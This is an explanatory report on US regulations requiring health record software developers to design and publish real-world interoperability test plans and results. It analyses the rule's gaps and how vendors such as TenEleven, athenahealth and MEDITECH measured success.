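# Developer-Designed Real-World Test Plans as Regulatory Evidence for Software Safety

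## What is a developer-designed real-world test?

In a developer-designed test, the maker of a product chooses the methods, setting, measures and expected results. The test is a real-world test when the maker runs it on the product in ordinary use at customers' sites, instead of in a laboratory. Some regulators accept the results as evidence that a product still meets their rules. The fullest example comes from the United States. Companies selling certified health records software there had to publish a yearly plan for such a test from 2021 and a yearly report of the results from 2023, until the government suspended most of this requirement in June 2025. Drug companies, carmakers and companies that build AI models also design tests of their own products.

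TenEleven Group (2022), which sells record software to mental health and addiction clinics, signed its 2023 real-world test plan in November 2022. One function the plan had to cover was sending a patient summary, a structured file of information such as diagnoses, medicines and allergies, to whoever treats the patient next. The company decided to count the summaries its customers sent successfully over at least three months at two or more client practices. It set no minimum, so no count could fail the test. Each summary sent would indicate that the software complied with the rules, while a failure to send any might mean that users did not understand the function or did not need it.

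In its results report, TenEleven (2024) gave a count of zero, as none of its clinics had sent a summary between July and September 2023. It also reported finding no non-conformities (failures of a certified product to meet a requirement of the certification programme) and stated that the software was "working in our production as it was certified". For the summaries, it relied on internal testing of the link to its messaging service.

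The conclusion is more reasonable than it sounds, because selected clinics sent 382,825 electronic prescriptions over the same three months with a success rate of 99.45 percent. The product therefore worked in the field where people used it. But the clinics sent no summaries, so the results don't show whether that feature works. A year later, TenEleven (2025) again reported zero summaries from its clinics, but this time it also reported 125,867 sent in a development environment that simulates live use.

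### Who designs, runs, judges and sees the test

Testing schemes differ in who designs the test, who runs it, who judges the outcome and who sees the result. TenEleven designed, ran and judged its own test, and anyone could read the result.

| | Scripted laboratory test | Developer-designed field test | Independent field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | The regulator, which publishes the steps in advance | The developer | The regulator or another outside body |
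| Who runs it | An accredited laboratory | The developer, with its customers | The outside body, at customers' sites |
| Who judges it | The laboratory and a certification body, against fixed requirements | The developer, in a report that a certification body receives | The outside body |
| Who sees the result | Buyers see that the product holds a certificate | Anyone, through a link on a public list | Varies with the scheme |

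The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs US health IT certification, has a scripted test for the same function that TenEleven counted. The procedure in ONC's *Transitions of care* (2016) is 34 printed pages long. The federal rule in eCFR's *Principles of proper conduct for ONC-ATLs* limits laboratories to tools and procedures that the National Coordinator has approved. The script covers delivery notices for both valid and invalid recipients. The underlying certification criterion (one listed capability that a product must show) also covers the receiving side. Under ONC's *Transitions of care* (2023), the software must correctly interpret empty sections of an incoming summary, record any errors, and either notify the user of them or let the user review them. A count of successful sends measures none of this. Within its range, the script therefore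 tests the product much more rigorously than the vendor's count does. However, vendors know every step beforehand, and some exploited this badly enough to end up in federal fraud cases.

ONC deliberately left the design of the field test to the developer. In its fact sheet, *Real World Testing*, ONC reasoned that the developer was best placed to choose the methods because customers differ in size, type of care, number of records and volume of data exchanged. It also steered developers away from pass/fail measures, saying that a yes or no would not show continuing interoperability. This partly explains TenEleven's missing threshold. ONC did define success: the software still complies with the criteria, it is exchanging health information in the settings where the developer markets it, and the information arrives and gets used. A result of zero does not meet that definition. The problem is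 that the developer applied the definition itself.

How much room this leaves is clearest where the count was not zero. AllegianceMD's *Real World Testing Results Report 2024* gives a success rate of 100 percent for sending summaries, 35 out of 35. AllegianceMD's denominator, however, was the number of summaries sent without error, minus invalid ones. A rate calculated that way can hardly come out at anything except 100 percent. For electronic prescriptions the company printed the subtraction:

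38,720 sent − 2,998 invalid = 35,722, and 35,722 ÷ 35,722 = 100%

If the 2,998 invalid prescriptions are included, the rate is 92.3 percent. Perhaps most of them were typing mistakes by clinic staff, which are not the software's fault, but AllegianceMD gave no breakdown. TruBridge (2026) also described its method as documenting the number of times customers successfully used a certified capability, so counting successes is not limited to small vendors' early attempts.

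Independent field tests had supporters before the US scheme existed. In comments to ONC, the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, backed the office's proposal for surveillance of products "in the field" (AMA, 2015). A plan can also combine the developer's own tests with independent ones. Updox, a messaging vendor, planned its own quarterly tests with outside partners and added the results of a yearly interoperability test from DirectTrust, an accreditation body. Updox still chose to include the DirectTrust results, but it did not write that test.

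### Why vendors want the certificate

Electronic health records store a clinic's or hospital's information about its patients, and clinicians also use them to order tests and write prescriptions. A software fault can hurt a patient without any visible sign of failure. If the software files a result under the wrong patient or drops an allergy from the list, the clinician acts on the incorrect information on the screen.

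Federal money largely created the market for certified products. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid paid doctors and hospitals to adopt certified record software and use it in prescribed ways. In a June 2015 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Achieving the Promise of Health Information Technology* (2017), Senator Bill Cassidy put the cost to taxpayers at $30 billion. By then, penalties for non-compliance were also starting. A later Medicare scheme, the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, also tied payment to certification. One of its measures for 2024 and 2025, which Project Cypress' *Required Test 7* reproduces, requires a clinician to create a patient summary with certified software and send it electronically for at least one referral. Buyers of an uncertified product can therefore lose income. The US Congress's *21st Century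 Cures Act* of 2016 provides a hardship exemption for doctors and hospitals whose software loses its certificate. In testimony after that law passed, ONC told the Senate that 97 percent of hospitals and three-quarters of office-based physicians used certified products.

Some users have less incentive to use the tested functions. TenEleven said that its clients did not take part in the Medicare scheme, and AllegianceMD reported that some of its customers preferred the payment penalty to the work of using the functions fully. A vendor may therefore need a certificate for a dozen capabilities when its customers use only three or four, which leaves little use of the others to observe in a field test.

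### Why a laboratory pass may not carry over to a hospital

In a laboratory, the product exchanges prepared data with a test tool that follows the standard. In a hospital, it usually exchanges data with another company's product, which the buyer has set up in its own way and with its own vocabulary. One Louisiana hospital group used one company's records for inpatients and another's for outpatients. Its chief medical information officer, Dr Vindell Washington, told the Senate HELP Committee at the 2015 hearing that moving a summary document between the two systems took a lot of re-engineering, even where both met the standard for it. Systems also still used different names for the same blood count, although a standard coding system for laboratory results had existed for about 21 years.

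Cassidy also said at the same hearing that the committee had heard of vendors and providers blocking the flow of patient information for business reasons. Laboratory scripts cannot reproduce this kind of blocking because it results from a commercial decision.

Doctors' groups had a broader complaint that included safety. The AMA objected that vendors could develop, test and certify software in computer labs unlike the places where people use the products, and it wanted impartial practising physicians involved in testing. VARinsights (2015) quoted a letter in which physicians told ONC that controlled certification testing was "not capable of identifying safety-related issues".

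These are good reasons to test in the field, but laboratory tests are still useful. A field test covers only what customers happen to do during the test period, while a laboratory test can create a rare event, such as a malformed file, in a function that no customer has used all year.

Congress acted mainly on the complaint about exchange. McDermott's *21st Century Cures*, a law firm's summary, describes lawmakers' concern that HITECH had spread electronic records without doing enough to make them work together. In February 2016 the Senate health committee approved a bill on interoperable records by 22 votes to 0, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Senate health IT bill clears committee* (2016). The Cures Act followed that year. Section 4002 makes it a condition of certification that the developer "has successfully tested the real world use of the technology for interoperability"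 in the type of setting where the developer would market it. MGMA (2017), writing for provider groups, counted real-world testing among the provisions that answered their long-standing concerns.

The wording requires the developer to test but doesn't specify who designs the test. ONC's 2020 rule gave that task to the developer. In the same section, Congress set up a separate reporting programme on usability, security and interoperability, with safeguards for independence that the real-world test lacks. Developers answer set questions, and outside bodies collect the answers, gather confidential feedback from users and write the reports. Developers of certified products may not receive the grants for that work.

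### Interoperability and safety

The US requirement concerned interoperability, which Congress defined as the secure exchange and use of health information between systems "without special effort on the part of the user", with complete access to that information for authorised purposes and no deliberate blocking. ONC's criteria for real-world testing follow this definition. They cover sending summaries, transmitting prescriptions, reporting to public health agencies, and giving patients and outside applications access to data. The fact sheet's list does not include dose checks or warnings about drug interactions. Usability tests of safety-related functions fall under a separate criterion, safety-enhanced design, which ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) does not include among those subject to real-world testing. A product could therefore pass every field test on the list even if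 its ordering screen made it easy to pick the wrong dose.

Interoperability affects safety indirectly, through several steps. Suppose a hospital starts a patient on the blood thinner warfarin and sends a summary to the family doctor at discharge. The clinic's software does not recognise the code for warfarin and leaves it off the imported medication list. The doctor, seeing no blood thinner, prescribes an anti-inflammatory painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. The patient or a pharmacist may catch the mistake, but if nobody does, the interoperability failure can injure the patient.

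Because the message arrived in this case, it would have been included in a count of summaries sent, and most of the vendors' other measures would also have counted it as a success. When the receiving system gave no explicit confirmation, Azalea Health treated a transmission as successful if no error message came back. It also searched its customer complaint records for failures, which is sensible but depends on somebody having noticed that a medicine was missing.

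To detect the missing warfarin, a tester has to compare the medicine list the hospital sent with the one that appeared at the clinic, item by item. TenEleven did something similar in its 2024 round, after its clinics had again imported nothing. In the company's own simulated environment, staff fed the software summaries for four invented patients and confirmed that all eight medicines in them reached the patients' records.

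## What did US rules require in a plan, and who checked it?

The federal rule on real-world testing (45 CFR 170.405) set the topics a plan had to cover and the dates for publishing it, but left most of the substance of the test to the developer. TenEleven, for example, chose how many fictional patients to create and whether to compare their medicines one by one.

According to HFMA's *ONC Cures Act Final Rule Summary* (2022), a digest of the 2020 rule for healthcare finance managers, ONC required field testing only after a product was certified, as a condition of keeping the certificate. A hospital could therefore buy a newly certified product that had passed tests only in the laboratory.

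### Which products, and by what dates

The rule covered six groups of certification criteria: care coordination, clinical quality measures, patients' access to their own records, reports to public health agencies, programming interfaces for outside apps, and secure messaging. A developer with a product certified for any of these criteria had to produce a plan every year, but one plan could cover all its products. ONC's *Real World Testing Resource Guide* (2025) lists later additions, including interfaces for getting an insurer's approval before treatment and decision support software, which advises clinicians on care. Decision support is more closely related to safety than anything on the original list, but the required testing was still for interoperability.

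Each year, every covered product with a certificate on 31 August had to appear in the developer's plan for the following calendar year. The developer sent the plan to its certification body, a private organisation that ONC authorises to certify products, early enough for a link to appear on ONC's public product list by 15 December. Testing took place during the calendar year the plan covered, and a link to the results report had to appear by 15 March of the following year.

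These dates could leave two and a half years between certification and published results. If a product was certified on 31 August 2022, the developer tested it in 2023 and published results by March 2024. If it was certified a day later, the developer could leave it out until the next plan, test it in 2024 and publish in March 2025. ONC allowed developers to include such products sooner but did not require it.

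The scheme also started later than ONC first intended. According to HFMA, the original timetable required plans by December 2020 and results by March 2022, after ONC dropped an earlier idea of a pilot year. ONC then extended the dates because of COVID-19, and the amended text, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, requires plans from 2021 and results from 2023.

### What a plan had to contain

A company representative with authority to bind the developer had to approve the plan. For each criterion, the plan had to address the elements below, which come from the rule's text in ONC's companion guide.

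| Element | What the plan had to state | What the developer chose |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How the test would show interoperability and conformance to the criterion's full scope | Log counts, observed sessions or simulation, and for how long |
| Care setting | The types of setting, with a reason for the choice | The sites and their number |
| Newer standards | How the test would cover every version of a standard to which the product was certified | Whether to adopt newer versions at all |
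| Milestones | A schedule | The dates within the test year |
| Expected outcomes | A description | Any pass mark |
| Measure | At least one | What to count, the denominator and the sample size |
| Justification | A reason for the overall approach | Which reasons to give |

The rule sets no minimum sample. In its guide, ONC asked for a denominator "where possible" because 100 successful downloads mean little without knowing how many downloads users attempted. That is good advice, but a plan without a denominator still met the rule. Developers could also use one measure for several criteria.

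The developer had to test in each type of setting in which it marketed the product. A company selling to urologists had to test in at least one urology practice, but it could choose which one. According to HFMA, the rule did not prohibit developers from paying customers to take part, though ONC warned that other laws, such as the anti-kickback law, might apply.

ONC did not require a pass mark either. It wrote that expected outcomes "do not necessarily have to include performance targets or benchmarks", and asked developers instead to explain why they had chosen a measure and how it demonstrated the function. The rule therefore allowed TenEleven to set no minimum count.

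When commenters on the 2020 rule asked for standard testing tools, ONC refused. According to HFMA, ONC argued that a catalogue of detailed specifications and checklists would be too complex, discourage innovation and save neither developers nor their customers any work. ONC also dropped a proposal to let a developer have its certification body oversee the testing, partly because it thought this might slow the development of new approaches.

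The argument is reasonable for test methods but much weaker for sample sizes and pass marks. ONC could have required each developer to name its own minimum sample, and a result that would count as failure, without dictating either number. Standard measures also turned out to be feasible. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024) adopted a set of interoperability measures, most with defined numerators and denominators, for the separate reporting programme that Congress had ordered. ONC estimated that developers covered by both schemes could use those measures to meet 25 to 50 percent of their real-world testing requirements, and it allowed them to do so but did not require it.

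The results report had to include the method, the settings, any updates to newer standards, the milestones met, the outcomes with any difficulties, and, like the plan, at least one measure. The rule did not require the developer to state whether the expected outcomes had occurred. ONC filled part of this gap in its guide by asking for reports that readers could trace back to the plan.

A developer could change its methods during the year. ONC recommended leaving the published plan unchanged and using the results report to describe the change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The developer was also supposed to submit the data from its original approach. If developers did this, a reader could compare the test they had promised with the one they ran, which is probably the main benefit of publishing a plan in advance.

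### From plan to result in ONC's own example

ONC's guide describes a fictional developer that sells health record software to paediatric practices. Its product is certified for a programming interface that lets outside apps request patient data. Another company makes one such app, the Child Wellness App, which gives parents a summary of their child's visit, test results and follow-up care. The developer plans to test the interface by studying how the app uses it.

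In December 2024 the developer sends the practices surveys and instructions on what to look for and how to record problems. It starts collecting data on 1 January 2025, meets with the practices in February to check that the procedure works, and follows up every quarter. It ends data collection in January 2026 and sends its report to the certification body on 1 February, six weeks before the public deadline.

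The plan has two measures for the parents' app. For the first, the developer removes patients' identities from the interface's log files and checks that only authorised users gained access and that the interface supports all the required types of data. It expects an error rate below 1 percent. The second measure covers several apps running at once. The developer uses the logs to check that apps can renew their access over periods of at least 90 days and that an app loses access when a patient withdraws permission. It expects access problems to be "rare" and treats the first year's error rates as a baseline.

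This is a better test than a count of messages sent because an outside company's app makes the requests, the checks cover several parts of the criterion, and the first measure has a numerical target that the product could miss. Still, a log showing that the interface returned a list of allergies doesn't show that the list was right. In a companion measure for an app that lets doctors search across many patients, the developer expects the number of requests to rise over time, but a rise would mostly show that the app was popular.

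ONC's example stops at the plan, so a result has to be imagined. Suppose the parents' app made 20,000 requests during the year and 150 of them failed:

150 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75%

The product meets the target. But suppose the failures affected 60 of the app's 500 users:

60 ÷ 500 = 12%

Now it misses by a wide margin. ONC's model plan for developers refers to an error rate "experienced by users" but doesn't define the denominator, so a developer could calculate the rate both ways before choosing one, and could defend either choice.

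For the reporting stage, ONC reprinted excerpts from four real results reports. In the best one, the developer gave the sample size and collection period, defined its measures, and compared monthly figures with the number of patient visits. The second had less context but compared successes with failures and explained the failures. In the third, the developer did not describe its sample, define success or explain its results. The fourth had columns of average and median results but did not indicate what they measured. ONC said the weaker examples lacked information but did not say they broke the rule.

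### Invented data, unused functions and withdrawn products

The 2020 rule allowed developers to use a test server and synthetic data (records of invented patients) as long as the plan explained why this suited real-world conditions. ONC later wanted developers to consider real patient data and live systems first, and it discouraged test platforms without prohibiting them. It accepted them alongside live data when customers used a function too little to produce enough live data. The guidance was not entirely consistent. One table in the guide lists data from test tools as a point in favour of a measure, but lists the use of a test tool as a proxy as a point against.

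Developers still had to test functions they had supplied to customers, even if hardly anyone used them. If no customer had the product by the time results were due, the developer had to report what it had done instead. Simulated exchanges and documented attempts to find a customer willing to help both counted. ONC also warned developers against scheduling tests for the end of the year, because a developer that found no use of a function in December would have no time to try another approach. When TenEleven found that its clinics had sent and imported nothing, it switched to a simulated environment, which was the kind of substitute ONC intended.

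Such a test has the same limits as a laboratory test. ONC had little choice, because the alternative was to exempt unused functions, which customers might start using soon afterward.

The treatment of withdrawn products is harder to defend. If a developer withdrew a product's certificate between the plan and the results report, it had to list the product, version and withdrawal date, and say whether the report included any of the product's data. It did not have to include the results, but ONC noted that it could if they supported its case, for example where an earlier version had performed well. A developer could therefore publish a withdrawn version's good results and leave out its bad ones. The 30-day duty to report failures partly limited this, but only for failures the developer had recognised as breaches of a criterion.

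### The duty to report failures

A developer that found a non-conformity during testing had to report it to its certification body within 30 days. This duty covered the full scope of any certification criterion, including faults outside the planned measures.

The cause of a failed data exchange is often disputed. ONC discussed a case in which developer A blames a failure on developer B's product, while B's own tests show no problem. The certification body would investigate and ask, among other things, why B's tests had missed the fault if A was right. Missing the fault unintentionally was not in itself a violation, although ONC thought it could point to weaknesses that B should fix in later plans. If B had known of the fault and deliberately changed its test or paperwork to avoid reporting it, B would have violated the reporting duty as well as the underlying criterion.

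ONC had thus foreseen that a developer might design a test to avoid a known defect. Proving this would be difficult, because an investigator would need evidence of what the developer knew when it chose the test. The duty to report failures also began only when the developer discovered them. A company that counted only successful messages would discover few failures and so have few to report.

### What the certification body checked

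According to HFMA, the certification body would check whether a plan contained the required elements but would not formally evaluate the quality of the testing approach. The federal code, in eCFR's *ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2011), requires the body to "review and confirm" that developers submit plans and results in accordance with the rule, and then to send them to ONC for publication.

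A complete document could need slightly more than a full set of headings. ONC told developers that the certification body might ask for clarification before accepting a document. It also wanted results reports to show how much effort the developer had made, so that the body could judge whether the necessary testing had been done. A strict reviewer might have sent back a very thin report on these grounds.

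The rule required the method to demonstrate conformance to the "full scope" of each criterion, which could have supported a much tougher review. On a literal reading, TenEleven's original plan to count successful sends fell well short of that requirement because it left out the receiving side. But a completeness review only involves checking whether the plan describes a method, and TenEleven's plan did.

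Developers pay the certification bodies, which gives the bodies a commercial reason to keep them happy. ONC's guide refers to a developer as the body's "customer", and the code requires a body to refund fees when, for instance, its own misconduct means that a product needs certifying again. As safeguards, each body needs accreditation under an international standard as well as ONC's authorisation, and ONC may observe its certification work on site without warning. For real-world test plans, however, the conflict of interest probably mattered less than the bodies' narrow task, because even a fully independent body would have accepted a weak test if it only had to check that the plan was complete.

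### Surveillance, direct review and penalties

Certification bodies separately had to check products after certification. Under the eCFR text, each body sends ONC a yearly surveillance plan, reports its findings at least quarterly, and submits a list of complaints received. Surveillance can be random or reactive, meaning prompted by a complaint or other sign of trouble. When a body finds a non-conformity that leads to corrective action, the public product list must show which requirement the product failed, a summary of the problem, the developer's explanation where available, and the dates for fixing it.

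A certification body could use real-world test results to decide what to inspect. This was the main way a developer's own test might lead to an independent one. But in the same 2020 rule that created the developer-designed test, ONC stopped requiring these bodies to conduct random surveillance in the field, as HFMA also records. They could still choose to do it. As a result, the only field test every covered product had to undergo was the one its maker designed.

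ONC oversees the certification bodies and can also review a product or developer directly. Under the eCFR text, a certification body has one week to tell ONC about anything that might justify such a review. ONC's (2016) oversight rule sets out these stages: a notice of potential or actual non-conformity, corrective action, suspension of the certificate, termination, and a right of appeal. After a termination, ONC can ban the developer from certifying products, and a developer that returns faces closer scrutiny.

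The simplest way to breach the real-world testing rules was to miss the certification body's deadline for filing a required document, in which case the body had to record a non-conformity. ONC warned that failure to meet all the testing requirements could lead to direct review and put the developer's certificate at risk. Terminating a certificate is a severe penalty because it also harms customers, whose Medicare payments can depend on using certified software. That may make it a credible threat against a company that refuses to file anything, but it is badly suited to one that files a complete plan for a weak test.

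From April 2022, developers also had to attest twice a year that they met the conditions of certification. The certification body reviewed these attestations and ONC made them public. For real-world testing, according to ONC's summary, developers attested that they submitted plans and results meeting the rule's requirements and reported non-conformities within 30 days, which they could do truthfully even if their tests were undemanding.

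### The gap for frequently updated products

In 2024, ONC corrected a flaw in the 31 August cut-off. Developers often update certified software several times a year. Under "inherited certified status", an updated version can take over the old version's certificate without new laboratory tests if the certification body finds that the changes do not harm the certified functions. But the new version gets its own entry on the product list and a new certification date.

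Suppose version 1 of a product had a certificate on 31 August 2022 and appeared in the plan for 2023. In October 2022 the developer released version 2 under inherited status and withdrew version 1. Version 2 was certified after the cut-off for the 2023 plan. Version 1 no longer had a certificate, and the developer did not have to report results for it. The software could therefore drop out of the 2023 test even though hospitals were still using essentially the same product. If the developer did this every autumn, it might never have to report results for the product.

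ONC described this as an anomaly that could exclude products "inadvertently", and it gave no example of a vendor exploiting it. But it recognised the incentive, writing that the correction would also prevent developers from avoiding or delaying tests of updated versions. Under the new rule, which took effect on 8 February 2024, a developer that updated a product under inherited status after the August cut-off had to include the newer version in its results report. In the example, version 2 would replace version 1 in the 2023 test. The developer did not have to write a new plan, so the newer version went through a test designed for the older one. That seems acceptable for small updates, the only kind that inherited status is meant to cover.

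Many commenters supported the change, according to ONC. One opposed real-world testing altogether, arguing that it added nothing to certification and that functions nobody had put into use should be exempt. ONC replied that Congress had required the testing. It added that developers had submitted more than 500 plans and results since December 2022, which gave the office insight into how they measured interoperability. Other commenters wanted ONC to define the measures further, to require more rigorous tests of standard code sets, and to make developers test products in the field before selling them. ONC declined these requests because it had not proposed changing the content of the tests.

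## What did the published plans and results reveal?

ONC counted the documents that developers filed, but neither ONC nor any certification body appears to have published an analysis of the quality of those documents. ONC's *Real World Testing Update* reported that all developers subject to the rule had submitted their first plans by the December 2021 deadline.

The one systematic review, *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* (Handley, Farlese and colleagues, 2025), was written by academic and industry researchers. It covered the 2022 and 2023 results of eight developers. These were the five with the largest shares of the hospital market and the five with the largest shares of the market for doctors' practices, with two companies on both lists.

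The researchers looked only at the criterion for exchanging patient summaries. Three researchers read each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For each of six parts of the criterion, they recorded whether the developer had reported anything, and whether a reader could tell from it how often exchanges succeeded or failed.

In each year, seven of the eight developers reported something about receiving summaries. Six reported something about sending them in 2022 (for 2023, the paper gives five in its text and six in its table). Two reported on detecting invalid summaries and one on displaying them. None reported on the other two parts, opening a particular kind of packaged file and showing the sections of a summary one at a time. The researchers concluded that no developer in either year had presented any of these results meaningfully enough for a reader to judge success.

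A score of zero seems slightly harsh. The researchers define a meaningful measure as one that compares successes or failures with the total number of attempts. Their table lists a success rate for sent summaries from one hospital vendor, MEDITECH, and percentages of valid and invalid documents from another company. Both seem to fit the definition, and the researchers don't explain why they fell short. The gaps in coverage are harder to dispute, because the rule required a method that addressed the full scope of each criterion. Handley and colleagues also acknowledge that smaller developers, or measures for other criteria, may have done better.

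### Seven developers in 2023

The seven developers in the table below are a convenience sample. Three are large companies that the academic review also covered, and four are smaller ones whose documents are easy to find online. The sample is neither random nor large enough to represent everyone who filed.

The figures for the large companies come from eClinicalWorks' *Real World Testing - 2023 Results Report* (2024), athenahealth's *athenaClinicals v20 & v22 2023 Real World Test Results* and MEDITECH's *2023 Real World Testing Results Report*. Those for the smaller companies come from Azalea Health's *2023 RWT Results Report* (2024), AllegianceMD's *Real World Testing Results Report 2023*, EHR Your Way's *Real World Testing Results* and the report in which TenEleven Group counted zero summaries. Azalea Health's report covers a product for small hospitals. All rows concern patient summaries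 except EHR Your Way's, which concerns requests from outside apps.

| Developer | Measure and amount | Data | Pass mark | Result | Problems admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | 1.6 million summaries sent and 5.4 million received in a year | Live logs | None | Monthly counts | None for this measure |
| athenahealth | 1.24 million summaries sent and 9.5 million views of received ones in three months | Live logs, plus a few sample documents | None for summaries; 99% for prescriptions and app requests | Counts of successes; samples displayed correctly | Invalid addresses, expired certificates, messages the receiver could not process |
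| MEDITECH | 33.6 million transactions at 243 organisations | Live logs | None | 98.83% success | "No challenges encountered" |
| Azalea Health | 460 summaries sent by 7 clients and 18 received by 3, in 90 days | Live use | None beside the counts | Counts by type of hospital | None beside the counts |
| AllegianceMD | 32 summaries sent and 51 received at 18 clinics | Live use | None beside the rates | 100% for both | Clients rarely exchange summaries |
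| EHR Your Way | 8 requests | Request logs | None beside the rate | 7 of 7, or 100% | One invalid request, left out |
| TenEleven Group | 0 summaries in three months | Live use, then an internal test | None | No non-conformities | No customer use |

A hospital choosing between these products could not use the table to rank them. For received summaries, eClinicalWorks counted documents, while athenahealth counted the times users viewed them. Ten views could mean ten documents or one document that ten people opened. The *Real World Testing Results Report 2023* from NeoDeck, a small developer, makes comparison harder still because it uses the number of software licences, 765, as the denominator for several measures. Dividing by licences gives an idea of how widely customers use a function, but a reader would need the number of attempts to find out how often it works.

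The small numbers at the bottom of the table partly reflect the market. Among hospitals using Azalea Health's product, 21 clients created 5,049 summaries, but only seven clients sent any. Hospitals the company classed as other small, rural hospitals created 2,389 and sent only three. Behavioural health hospitals created 183 and sent none. The breakdown by setting is useful because a single total would have hidden that the test produced almost no evidence about two of the four kinds of hospital.

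### Counts of use, success rates and checks of content

Most of the measures in these reports are counts of how often customers used a function, success rates, or checks that the right information arrived.

A count can show that a function works for somebody. It can also reveal a total breakdown, if the developer compares it with an earlier count and investigates the change. One of eClinicalWorks' measures shows how little counting may achieve. To test data export, which lets a practice extract copies of its patients' records, the company counted export requests and the files they successfully produced. Requests ran at about 360 a month until June 2023, then fell to 193 in August, 29 in October and 19 in December. The number of files fell from 4.2 million in January to 211,427 in December.

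The company published these figures without comment. Customers may have moved to a newer export function, which would be harmless, but a fault that prevented most exports from starting could have produced similar numbers. The test could not distinguish between these explanations because the plan had no pass mark and no count of failed requests.

A rate of success is better because it includes the failures. The most informative example in the seven reports is athenahealth's measure for immunisation messages, which doctors' software sends to the vaccination databases that public health agencies run. The company planned to go through its system logs for each type of message, and reported the following for vaccinations given between June and August 2023:

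| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| Successful | 75,209,026 |
| Errors that customers had to deal with | 77,554 |
| Errors that required athenahealth to change how it mapped its data | 4,597 |

The two kinds of error add up to about 0.11 percent of the total. The second kind arose because individual registries had their own requirements. If a state changed its format and athenahealth did not adapt, the number in the last row would rise sharply, and the company would know where to look for the problem. An outside agency also receives the messages, so it can notice a failure too.

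The measure still had weaknesses. athenahealth set no limit on errors, and it alone decided which were the customer's responsibility. A correctly formatted message recording the wrong vaccine would probably count as a success.

Only a check of content can catch that kind of mistake, and such checks were rare and small. For clinical quality measures (statistics such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood sugar is under control), athenahealth argued that live data varied too much to verify the calculations. It instead ran automated test cases with known inputs in a controlled copy of its system, and 99.23 percent passed, just above its pass mark of 99 percent. This is a good design because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The pass mark is more questionable, because the criterion requires software to calculate every certified quality measure. The company did not explain why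 the other 0.77 percent of cases failed, and the faults might have been in the product or in the tests.

MEDITECH ran a similar check on reports to cancer registries. On an internal system, it entered cancer diagnoses for invented patients and confirmed that the software produced a report in all 36 cases. It also entered other diagnoses and confirmed that no report appeared. The cancer cases could show whether the software had failed to create a required report, which log counts can't show even for millions of live messages.

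### What readers can find in the counts

Some published counts allow comparisons that the developers did not make. eClinicalWorks listed prescription messages by type and month but did not calculate any rates. Some of these types are pairs of requests and responses, so a reader can compare their totals.

In January 2023 its customers sent 7,983,681 requests for a patient's medication history and received 7,978,077 responses, or 99.9 percent. Requests to cancel a prescription look quite different. Over the year customers sent 3,528,904 of them and received 3,054,704 responses:

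3,528,904 − 3,054,704 = 474,200, and 474,200 ÷ 3,528,904 = 13.4%

The gap may exist because some pharmacies did not support these responses or cancelled the prescription without replying. The totals also don't match individual requests with their responses. Still, an unanswered cancellation matters more than most failed messages, because the patient may collect a medicine that the doctor has stopped. The link from interoperability to safety is again indirect, and the totals don't establish whether anyone came to harm. The gap is worth investigating, but the company did not question it in the report.

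In its test plan, eClinicalWorks said it expected Surescripts, the network that carries prescriptions to pharmacies, to accept and validate every prescription transaction. But the company then published only the number of transactions, which does not show whether Surescripts accepted them all.

MEDITECH did publish a rate for summaries, but did not follow it up. A success rate of 98.83 percent across 33.6 million transactions leaves a large number of failures:

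33,618,456 × 1.17% ≈ 393,000

(The figure is slightly higher if the 33.6 million includes only accepted messages.) The company gave no reasons for these failures alongside the result and reported that it had encountered no challenges. It also wrote that the number of accepted messages "well exceeded" the measurements in Medicare's incentive scheme. MEDITECH's *21st Century Cures Real World Testing Plan*, which covers an older product line, uses the same benchmark. MEDITECH expects customers to meet or surpass the scheme's requirements and promises to track error rates, but sets no limit on them. The Medicare measures concern how much doctors use a function, so a hospital could comfortably exceed them even if one message in 50 went missing.

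Several reports contain mistakes that a careful reviewer would probably have queried. eClinicalWorks reported that its customers sent 5,953,989 refill responses in April, 658,415 in May and 6,391,921 in June. Either someone dropped a digit or the function almost stopped working for a month. AllegianceMD described the same reporting interval as both two weeks in January and 12 months, and gave a total of 18 for sent summaries, followed by a denominator of 32. EHR Your Way listed a monitoring period that ended a year before it began. These are probably all typing errors, but they passed through the certification bodies and onto a public list, as one would expect when reviewers check only for completeness.

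### From plan to result

Publishing a plan in advance helps only if someone compares it with the result. athenahealth's *athenaClinicals v20 & v22 2023 Real World Test Plan* allows a close comparison because the company tested the same product and repeated each measure in its results.

In its plan, athenahealth promised to send one referral note, one general summary and one care plan to another company's or product's record system, where a user would display them. For incoming documents, it promised to pick several real ones of each type at random, from various kinds of practice, and examine them by hand. It wrote "No changes from plan" above its results, but described sending one referral note and one summary to athenaPractice and receiving one of each back. It mentioned no care plan and no random selection. athenaPractice is also an athenahealth product, so the company controlled both ends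 of the exchange.

The departures are small, and the plan did not rule out athenaPractice as the other system. But the random manual examination was the only planned step in which someone would have looked at the contents of real summaries from customers, and the results show no sign of it. The measures that were carried out as planned were those that could be calculated by querying the logs.

How a developer defines success can matter more than the pass mark. athenahealth expected over 99 percent of requests from outside apps to succeed, and reported 99.92 percent. According to a note below the figure, this counts "client error" responses as successes. A server returns a client error when it treats the request itself as faulty, for example because the app had no permission or asked for a record that doesn't exist.

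Counting client errors as successes can hide failures, although there is a reasonable argument for it, since the software should refuse an unauthorised app. Suppose an update broke the search function, so that the server answered "not found" for patients who were in the database. Each of those responses would count as a success, and the success rate would stay above 99 percent while apps failed to get the data. Reporting client errors separately would have solved the problem with almost no extra work.

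Similarly, athenahealth counted a prescription message as successful even if the pharmacy's system replied that its record was inactive, that the item was out of stock or that it did not support the transaction. This is fair as a test of the software, which had delivered the message, but the patient's prescription had not gone through. The company disclosed all these rules, which is more than many developers did. However, it did not disclose how many messages they affected, so outsiders cannot recalculate its 99.93 percent success rate for new prescriptions under a stricter definition.

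In 2023, CGM queried 247 sites that it hosts for its eMDs product and demonstrated functions that no customer had used. It did not publish the screenshots and other supporting files, but kept them on file. In a report on an earlier year and a different product, CGM disclosed that all its data came from a version whose certificate had since been withdrawn, because the updated version was not certified until 28 December 2022. The report therefore gave buyers of the new version results only for the old one.

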